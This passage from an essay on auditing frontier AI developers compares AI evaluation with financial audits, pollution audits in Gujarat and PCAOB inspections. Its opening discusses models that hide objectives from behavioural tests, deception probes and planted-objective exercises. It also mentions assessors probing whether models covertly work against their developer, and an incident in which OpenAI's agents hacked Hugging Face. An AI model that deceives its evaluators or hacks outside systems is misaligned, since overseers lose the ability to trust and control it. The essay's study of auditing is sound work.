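More time and better contracts may not be enough if the auditor mainly tests the model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective. A model with a hidden objective can give the same answers during testing as a model without one, in which case more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

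Seth and Sankarapu object to using good behaviour as proof that a model is not deceptive or has no hidden objectives. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to measure bias and robustness within set limits. If a model breaks into a test server, for example, the auditor has seen the capability.

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other policies with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and called the shortfall an "audit gap". California's SB 53 received the worst of their three ratings, and the EU's rules for the most capable models received the middle one. The ratings depend on how they read each text. SB 53, for example, doesn't expressly require proof that a model has no hidden objective. They say a developer may comply with a law even though nobody can verify the underlying claim, and an audit that checks only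 compliance has the same weakness.

They also want evaluators to look inside the models. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, however, about ten out of every eleven flags would be false alarms. The researchers also needed access to the models' internals, which outside evaluators don't usually have under current laws.

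Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with interpretability tools, which help explain a model's internal workings, did much better than a team that was denied access to data. The result supports deeper access, but the comparison doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data. Seth and Sankarapu say interpretability tools aren't yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

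A test can be informative without being conclusive. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would expose a hidden objective 50% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would expose it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. A clean result is uninformative only if the model would always hide its objective. Examining a model's internals doesn't provide proof either, because a probe that detects known kinds of deception may miss a new kind.

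Auditors can also use evidence besides the model's answers. Training records may show whether a developer rewarded behaviour that could encourage deception, and staff may know about incidents that the tests didn't reproduce. This evidence doesn't prove that a model has no hidden objective, but an auditor who knows how the company trained the model may detect deception that a test missed.

The reply is a convincing defence of testing, but it doesn't resolve the problem of comparing models. Two models can have the same clean record, yet one can still have a 1% chance of a hidden objective and the other a 10% chance, because the first model's tests were better at exposing one. To compare the records, a reader needs an estimate of how often each audit would have caught a hidden objective. Auditors could estimate this with exercises like the blind search, planting a hidden objective in a copy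 of each model and seeing how often the audit finds it. They would still have to assume that a planted objective is about as easy to find as a natural one.

### Money and people

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit could cost several million dollars a year. A large developer could probably afford an AAL-2 audit, although its staff would also have to spend time helping the auditors.

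Finding qualified auditors may be harder. An audit can require expertise in AI testing, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and few organisations have all four. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists, and that universities supply some of the experts. They also want funding for regular public estimates of how many audits the field can carry out, because laws that require more audits than good auditors can do would encourage poor audits.

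If each of the 12 developers whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored had six embedded evaluators, like METR's team at Anthropic, the industry would need about 72, before counting outside specialists or replacements. That isn't many people for a large industry, but they would need rare skills and no conflicts of interest with the companies. Auditors may also turn down the most dangerous systems, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow recognised practices, as long as it doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability for the same harm.

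## What auditing did for comparability in financial reporting

AI audits are too new to show whether auditing makes developers' claims easier to compare. Financial reporting has a much longer record, and accounting researchers have worked out how to measure comparability. They have also studied companies that share an auditor, countries that changed their accounting rules, and companies whose managers vouch for their own controls without an auditor's opinion.

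### A measure of comparability

*The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability* (De Franco, Kothari and Verdi, 2011) treats each company's accounting as a function that turns economic events into reported earnings. Two companies' accounts are comparable if the same events would lead to similar reported earnings at both.

Researchers can't observe every event that affects a company, so De Franco and his co-authors use its stock return, the change in its share price over a quarter, as a stand-in. For each company, they take 16 quarters of data and fit a straight line:

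earnings = a + b × return + error

Earnings here are the quarter's net income before extraordinary items, divided by the company's market value at the start of the quarter. The number a is the earnings the company tends to report when its share price doesn't move, and b is how strongly its earnings respond to good or bad news.

The next step is to put company X's returns through both X's line and company Y's line, which shows what each company's accounting would make of the same events. The score is the average gap between the two predictions, with a minus sign so that a higher score means greater comparability:

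comparability of X with Y = −(1/16) × Σ |(a_X + b_X × R) − (a_Y + b_Y × R)|

R is X's return in a given quarter, and the sum covers all 16 quarters. Two companies with identical lines score zero, the highest possible score.

Suppose X has a = 1% and b = 0.10, while Y has a = 2% and b = 0.02. X's share price rises by 10% in each of eight quarters and falls by 5% in each of the other eight.

| X's return | Earnings on X's line | Earnings on Y's line | Gap |
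|---|---|---|---|
| +10% (eight quarters) | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.2 points |
| −5% (eight quarters) | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.4 points |

The average gap is 0.8 points, so the score is −0.8. The two companies' accounts would look almost the same after good news, but after bad news Y's accounting would show nearly four times the earnings that X's would.

In a random sample of 635,777 pairs of companies from 2005, the median comparability score was −2.7 and the mean was −5.1. As expected, banks scored as more comparable with other banks (−2.7 on average) than with manufacturers (−4.2). In a separate sample, companies averaged −0.6 against their four closest peers.

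De Franco and colleagues checked the scores against 1,000 reports by stock analysts, who often value a company by comparing it with others. If a company's score was one standard deviation higher, the chance that an analyst had picked it as a benchmark was 55% rather than 50%. Analysts also forecast earnings more accurately for companies with more comparable accounts (by about 23% for one standard deviation) and disagreed less about them. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way if analysts press companies to adopt more comparable methods.

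Returns explain only 12% of the variation in the average company's earnings, and the score leaves out the rest. If X and Y have the same line, they get a perfect score even if Y's earnings often fall far from it. The score also covers only earnings, not the balance sheet. Share prices may reflect news about one company sooner than about another, perhaps because more institutions follow it, so two companies can look less comparable even if their accounting is identical. De Franco and colleagues tried other versions meant to address some of these problems and got similar results.

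A high comparability score doesn't show that either company's accounts are right. If both companies fail to write down assets that have lost value, their accounts may match closely. An investor might still rank the two correctly but would misjudge whether either could repay a loan.

The same idea would work for AI, and in one respect it would be easier to apply. Accounting researchers have to estimate how Y's accountants would have reported X's year, but an AI tester could run both developers' procedures on the same model and compare the results. In the earlier invented example, developers A and B published 22% and 25% for models whose true rate was 30%. If their procedures and reporting habits also gave 22% and 25% on one shared model, their comparability on that model would be −3 points. Readers can't work this out from system cards, because developers mostly publish results for their own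 models.

### When companies share an auditor

Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit most of the US stock market by value. Auditing standards are fairly general, so each firm writes its own working rules for applying them and for interpreting the accounting rules. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) calls the result "audit style" and tests whether it makes a firm's clients' accounts more alike.

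The study compared nearly 2.5 million pairs of US companies, drawn from about 6,000 companies between 1987 and 2011. The companies in each pair were matched by industry and year. The study compared their accruals, the difference between a company's earnings and its cash flow. Accruals depend on judgement, so auditors have more influence over them than over cash.

On average, two companies' accruals differed by 11.3% of total assets. If the companies had the same Big Four auditor, the gap was about 0.1 percentage points smaller, after allowing for differences such as size, debt and cash flow. Their quarterly earnings also moved together slightly more closely. The effect is statistically significant, but 0.1 percentage points is less than 1% of the average gap.

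Similar companies may choose the same auditor, so Francis and colleagues looked at companies that switched. When one company in a pair moved to the other's auditor, the gap between their accruals shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 points, depending on how many years the study included. They use 0.4 points as a rough figure, which is about 5.5% of the median company's operating profit and large enough to matter to an investor.

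In the reverse test, where two companies had shared an auditor and one of them left, their accruals did not diverge by a statistically significant amount in any period. Francis and colleagues say they have no explanation. A company might keep its old accounting habits after changing auditors, but those habits should also have slowed convergence between companies that began sharing an auditor.

Other checks support the idea of audit style. Sharing an auditor had no significant effect on the similarity of two companies' cash flows, as expected if auditors influence accounts through judgements about accruals. The main result also held after excluding pairs whose auditor specialised in their industry, which removes one reason for similar companies to choose the same firm. Smaller audit firms showed only weak and inconsistent signs of a style, possibly because they have less money to spend on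 in-house rules. A later study, *Auditor style and financial reporting similarity*, found that companies with the same auditor also have more similar line items in their accounts.

The style effect is therefore probably real, though the main estimate is small. The study can't show how much auditing adds to comparability, because every company in it had an auditor. Francis and colleagues also don't know whether accounts would differ more or less across the market if auditors had no styles of their own.

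Similar accounts aren't necessarily better. An auditor may impose one treatment on companies that ought to look different, a problem with uniformity that has long worried accountants. Baugh and Schmardebeck, in *Auditor Style and Common Disclosure Issues*, raise the further concern that when an audit firm makes decisions centrally, a mistaken decision can spread to many clients.

### Several auditors in one industry

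Only 22% of the company pairs in Francis and colleagues' sample had the same auditor. For the other 78%, a reader comparing two companies was also, to some extent, comparing their auditors. If every frontier AI developer hired a different auditor, the same would be true of every comparison between developers.

Auditor style could matter more in AI than in accounting. The Big Four interpret the same detailed accounting rules, while AI auditors may still have to decide which capabilities to test and how much effort to put into eliciting them.

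Using one auditor for the whole industry would remove the differences between auditors, but any mistake in that auditor's methods would affect every report. Overlapping audits would be a compromise. Suppose one auditor examines developers C and D, and another examines D and E. Their disagreement about D gives readers a rough idea of how much the auditors differ, and readers can allow for that difference when comparing C with E. This works only if an auditor's methods affect every developer's model in about the same way, which Gringras's experiments with harnesses give some reason to doubt.

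### The same rules, with and without enforcement

Since 2005, EU law has required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) in their consolidated accounts. Dozens of countries have made similar changes. The EU adopted IFRS partly to make accounts comparable across borders, so the switch is a large-scale test of what common standards can do.

Early studies found that stock markets worked better after the switch to mandatory IFRS reporting. But several European countries had tightened enforcement of accounting rules at the same time, so it was hard to tell which change had caused the improvement. Christensen, Hail and Leuz tried to separate the two in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (2013). They asked securities regulators, accountants at PwC and academics when enforcement had changed in 56 countries between 2001 and 2009. They then looked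 at liquidity, or how cheaply investors can buy and sell shares. Liquidity tends to improve when investors trust the available information, and it responds quickly enough for researchers to distinguish the effects of changes made a few months apart.

Across all countries, the switch to IFRS had little effect on liquidity. The gains were concentrated in five European countries, where liquidity rose by 18% to 23%: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. These countries had also made substantial changes to enforcement, such as creating new supervisory agencies and reviewing accounts without waiting for a complaint.

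Other countries with strong regulators that didn't change their enforcement had much smaller gains, mostly too small to distinguish from zero, so good institutions alone don't seem to explain why the new standards worked in these countries. Some companies had adopted IFRS before it became compulsory, so the mandate barely changed their rules. Their liquidity improved too, but only in the countries that changed enforcement. Japan tightened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS, and Christensen and colleagues found gains there as well.

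This is good evidence that the new standards were not the main cause of the gains. It is weaker evidence that enforcement was, because governments didn't change enforcement at random and may have improved other things, such as audit regulation, at the same time. Higher liquidity also doesn't show that accounts became more comparable, because investors might trade more readily if they trust each company's accounts, even if they can't compare them any better.

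Cascino and Gassen (2015), in *What Drives the Comparability Effect of Mandatory IFRS Adoption?*, measured comparability directly by adapting De Franco and colleagues' method to compare companies in the same industry but different countries, before and after 2005. Comparability improved marginally overall.

To find out why, they collected data by hand on how well German and Italian companies followed the new rules. Compliance varied with a company's type of auditor, how independent its board was and whether the government owned part of it. Only companies with strong incentives to comply became substantially more comparable, and the improvement was larger in countries with tighter enforcement.

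Cascino and Gassen also found that listed companies that adopted IFRS became less comparable with private companies in their own country that still used national rules. If regulators develop common reporting only for large frontier developers, the state AI laws could similarly make those developers harder to compare with small ones.

Other researchers are more positive about IFRS. Cascino and Gassen cite a study of 17 European countries that found greater comparability after the switch. ICAEW's *The Effects of Mandatory IFRS Adoption in the EU*, a review of the research, calls the benefits uneven and the standards' contribution to them unclear.

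A common AI test that nobody enforced could therefore disappoint its supporters, because developers could adopt it in name while differing in how many attempts they allow or which version of the model they test. Enforcement alone wouldn't be enough either, because an AI regulator that could enforce only each developer's own framework would lack the national rules that Japan's regulators had.

### Management's word and the auditor's

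The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, allows a more direct comparison between self-attestation and outside checking. Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to give a separate opinion on those controls. Smaller companies are exempt from 404(b), so their investors have only the managers' assessment.

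*Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham, 2011) used audit firms' private records from the early years of Section 404 to examine whether companies or their auditors found the faults in companies' internal controls. Auditors had detected about three-quarters of the faults that remained uncorrected, usually by testing the controls. Companies also tended to rate faults as less severe than their auditors did.

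The rating matters because a company must publicly disclose only the most serious faults, called material weaknesses. If managers put a fault in a lower category, investors may never hear of it. AI developers make a similar decision when they judge whether an event counts as a critical safety incident or whether a model has reached a threshold. Two companies could both report no serious problems because neither has any, or because one defines "serious" more narrowly.

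The three-quarters figure may overstate how much the companies would have missed on their own. Managers who knew an auditor was coming might have left some of the searching to the auditor. The study also covered fairly small companies that were new to the process.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But it estimates that companies that failed to disclose weak controls, and so didn't fix them, lost $719 million in later earnings. It also estimates that the failure to disclose delayed a total fall of $935 million in these companies' market value.

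These costs and savings can't simply be netted against each other. The $935 million is a delayed fall in share prices, so investors who sold before the fall gained at the expense of those who bought. The people who save the fees also don't always bear the costs. In addition, the researchers had to estimate which companies had unreported weaknesses. Still, the estimated loss of earnings alone is nearly twice the saving in fees.

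An auditor's opinion doesn't guarantee that weaknesses in a company's financial controls are reported. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weaknesses while the errors were happening, and the share fell over time. Companies with large auditors were less likely to have reported them.

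Rice and Weber's result shows that a clean report on controls can be wrong, including at companies big enough to need an auditor's opinion. It doesn't show how often auditors miss weaknesses in general, because Rice and Weber started with companies whose accounts had gone wrong. For AI audits, the three studies together suggest that an outside check will probably find problems the developer missed or played down, and that some will remain hidden.

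### Who checks the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes the results. An audit counts as deficient if the auditor didn't gather enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest deficiency rates for the six largest firms.

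| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

When an audit is deficient, the auditor hasn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts are accurate, but they may still be accurate. The PCAOB (2026) makes this point in its report on Deloitte, where inspectors found deficiencies in three of 64 audits. Deficiency rates also don't represent all audits, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review for their risk. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not meant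 to be a full assessment of an audit firm.

Within one year, the table is a fairly good basis for comparison, because one inspector applies the same standards to every firm. The 2025 gap between Deloitte and KPMG is about five audits out of the 64 inspected at each firm, which could be due to chance. The gap between the Big Four and the other two firms is much too large to be due to chance, although the inspector may have chosen riskier audits at some firms than at others.

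Comparing years is harder. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It then rose to 26% before falling to 8% in 2025. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) offers a less flattering explanation, that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings, though it describes this as speculation about a confidential process. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been about 14% to 17%. The previous year's reports on the Big Four all had the same date, but the new ones were spread over two months, with EY's last. Since the start of the second Trump administration, the Securities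 and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

There are other signs of a less active regulator. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit cases completed in 2025 before the PCAOB's chair left in July, and five under her acting successor. But fewer enforcement cases don't prove that inspectors became more lenient, and the Big Four's inspection results had already improved in 2024, before most of these changes.

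Investors have the same difficulty with audit inspections that readers have with AI safety scores. A drop from 20% to 8% could mean that the audits improved or that the inspectors changed how they work. To find out, someone would have to re-inspect a sample of the 2025 audits using the 2024 approach.

### What AI doesn't have yet

Companies report earnings in money, so an analyst can divide earnings by market value to compare a large company with a small one. AI developers' percentages come from different tests and have no such common meaning. A common unit didn't make accounts comparable by itself, as the marginal effect of IFRS shows, but without one researchers couldn't have measured how far from comparable the accounts were.

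Companies in the same market also mostly follow the same accounting rules, and their auditors follow the same auditing standards. Frontier AI has neither, so developers tend to use their own frameworks, much as if each bank could write its own definition of a bad loan.

California will register AI auditors from 2029, but a register only shows who is allowed to audit. The PCAOB also inspects audit firms. Its inspectors reopen a sample of each firm's work and publish how often the evidence was insufficient, which gives investors some basis for comparing how much to trust different auditors' clean opinions. Readers of AI audits would need similar information, especially if several auditors with different methods served the industry. The doubts about the 2025 results are a reason to give an inspector of AI auditors secure funding and to have it publish any change in its methods.

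AI developers also face weaker liability than companies do for their financial reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify their company's accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Investors can sue both the company and its auditor. Under the state AI laws, a developer risks a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. That gives a large developer little financial reason to run a common test carefully, particularly if a careful test is more likely to show that its model is dangerous. This matters because, in the IFRS research, companies with stronger reasons to comply gained the most comparability.

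## How choosing and paying the auditor changes the findings

In many industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor, which gives auditors an incentive to favor the company. An outside audit can therefore bring back the bias it was meant to remove.

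In the earlier invented example, an audit raised developer B's figure from 25% to 30% by correcting its selective reporting. If B had picked and paid the auditor, the auditor would have had a reason to accept 25%. If it did, readers would probably trust the biased figure more because it had an auditor's name on it.

A developer's choice of auditor can change the findings even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are borderline, and each auditor has a 50% chance of passing them. If the developer sounds out three auditors who judge independently, it has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of finding at least one who would pass them. A competitor with identical safeguards has a 50% chance if it sounds out only one auditor.

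### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

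Under the existing rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

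The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
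3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The percentages below combine the study's main estimates for all the pollutants it compared.

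| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat visits | About 56% | About 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Under the reformed system, auditors reported 39% of particulate matter (soot and dust) readings as just below the limit, while the repeat visits found 14% in that range.

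The usual system was particularly bad for comparing plants because clean and dirty plants got nearly the same figures. Auditors reported particulate matter between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. On repeat visits, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit, while some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reformed system, so the reform didn't succeed just by attracting more honest auditors. Differences in actual pollution can't explain the gap either, because plants in the reformed system were, if anything, polluting less.

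About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

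The average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had records of breaking the rules and their other readings were also high.

### Four changes in one package

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat readings or the accuracy bonus.

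Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody repeats the auditor's readings, a plant can pay the auditor on the side for a good report, whatever the official fee. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when some readings are repeated. And random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

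The evidence about two parts of the reform is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations after allowing for trends. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at plants under the usual system, perhaps because they realised those readings might be checked too. But neither comparison was randomised, so something else may have contributed.

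The reform would be harder to copy in AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard measurement method, so a second reading shows fairly clearly whether the first was wrong. Two competent AI testers can get different results because they used different harnesses. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for guessing which harness the second tester would use. An AI regulator could assign and pay auditors straight away, but it would need a common test procedure before repeat tests could show which auditors were biased.

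### Inspectors who find fewer violations

Auditors may notice different things even when they want to be accurate. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied the inspectors who check whether brands' suppliers follow codes of conduct. The sample covered nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide, according to Hugill, Short and Toffel's 2021 summary of the research.

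Audit teams recorded fewer violations if they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or were all male. They also recorded fewer when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. If a brand compares two factories by their number of violations, the difference could therefore come from the audit teams or from who paid them.

This research is less conclusive than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the inspectors at random. A team may find fewer violations on a second visit because the factory fixed those found on the first. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from those that don't. Still, the result on payment is in the same direction as the experiment's, and it comes from a different industry and many more countries.

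Evaluators have started to work with the same AI developers repeatedly, and this familiarity could affect their findings. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, know the company's systems better than newcomers would, but they may also become less critical. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but the replacements would know the systems less well. Rotation also isn't enough by itself, because under Gujarat's three-year limit a plant could simply replace one lenient auditor with another.

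### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law from the AI Act, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024.

The Act deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest. The fee can't depend on the result, an auditor can't have sold related non-audit services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and no firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

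All the audits use the same three labels (positive, positive with comments, and negative) and aim for the same level of confidence, reasonable assurance. But the Act and the Commission's detailed audit rules don't prescribe common tests or a common materiality threshold (the size of error an auditor treats as significant). Auditors choose their own and explain them in their reports.

Suppose platforms X and Y both mishandle 7% of users' complaints. X's auditor tolerates errors in up to 10% of the cases it samples, and Y's auditor tolerates 5%. With large enough samples, X gets a positive conclusion and Y a negative one. Auditors may also interpret the law's wording differently. For example, platforms must deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner, and two auditors may disagree about how many hours that allows.

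The overall opinion is even less useful for comparison. A negative conclusion on one obligation makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with one failure gets the same label as a platform with twenty. Readers can learn more by comparing conclusions on a single obligation, but only if the auditors used similar tests and thresholds.

Illinois's audits may be just as hard to compare from 2028, because that state's law doesn't name common methods either.

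### Mortgage ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Credit rating agencies had a common scale and still misled investors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could go to a more compliant competitor if an agency's staff wouldn't award the top rating, AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by the US Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

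Payment wasn't the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But other research suggests that payment affects ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

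The Boeing 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because some of the people who checked its safety worked for Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees carry out parts of safety certification on its behalf. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

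A US House committee that investigated the crashes criticised the FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff. It reported that 39% of those who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure. Boeing's staff had careers and colleagues to think about when they decided whether to raise a problem, though government engineers might also have missed the fault. An AI evaluator working in a developer's office is more independent than Boeing's staff were, because the developer isn't its employer.

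### Who pays AI evaluators

Most AI evaluators in 2026 work under voluntary agreements, so the terms vary. METR uses developers' models free of charge but takes no money from them, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

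Other organisations accept payment from developers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that xAI paid it for model evaluations in 2025 and that Anthropic paid it for a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. Anthropic also pays Accenture for its embedded evaluation. A paid evaluator can be accurate, as the better auditors in Gujarat presumably were, but a reader should know about the payment before comparing its findings with those of an unpaid evaluator.

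An evaluator that refuses fees still has an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, because they control access to their unreleased models. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the project. For instance, METR offered companies a "silent exit", which presumably let them withdraw without a public announcement. If so, readers couldn't know whether a company with worse results had dropped out.

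Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes of METR says the organization has to compete with AI companies for staff who can follow increasingly complex safety arguments. Donors may not want to match developers' salaries indefinitely. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may also hesitate to embarrass it.

### Choosing the questions and the redactions

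A developer can limit what an audit finds by giving even a strict assessor a narrow question. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Limits on scope or publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
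| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful actions | Not stated | Narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

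Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from interviews with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That protects readers to some extent, but they still won't learn what the employee said.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the question that an Illinois auditor will have to answer.

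METR may find more problems at Anthropic simply because it has broader access there. A developer that wanted to look safe would therefore have a reason to agree to less access.

Redactions can also change the findings that readers see. In its spring project covering four companies, METR had to judge whether the evidence a company removed was relevant to its conclusions, a decision it calls subjective. Some of the supporting detail was removed without a specific note to readers. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings from a later pilot.

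There is little sign so far that developers have dropped evaluators for being too critical. Anthropic gave METR its widest access yet after METR publicly said that one of Anthropic's reports didn't support its conclusion. But no rule required Anthropic to do so, and another developer could invite a less critical evaluator.

More access can also weaken independence. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he worries that auditors who work beside a company's staff will befriend them and find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An outside body could reduce that risk without reducing access by assigning the auditors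 and limiting how long they stay.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on conversations with staff need those staff to feel free to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's records of the attack.

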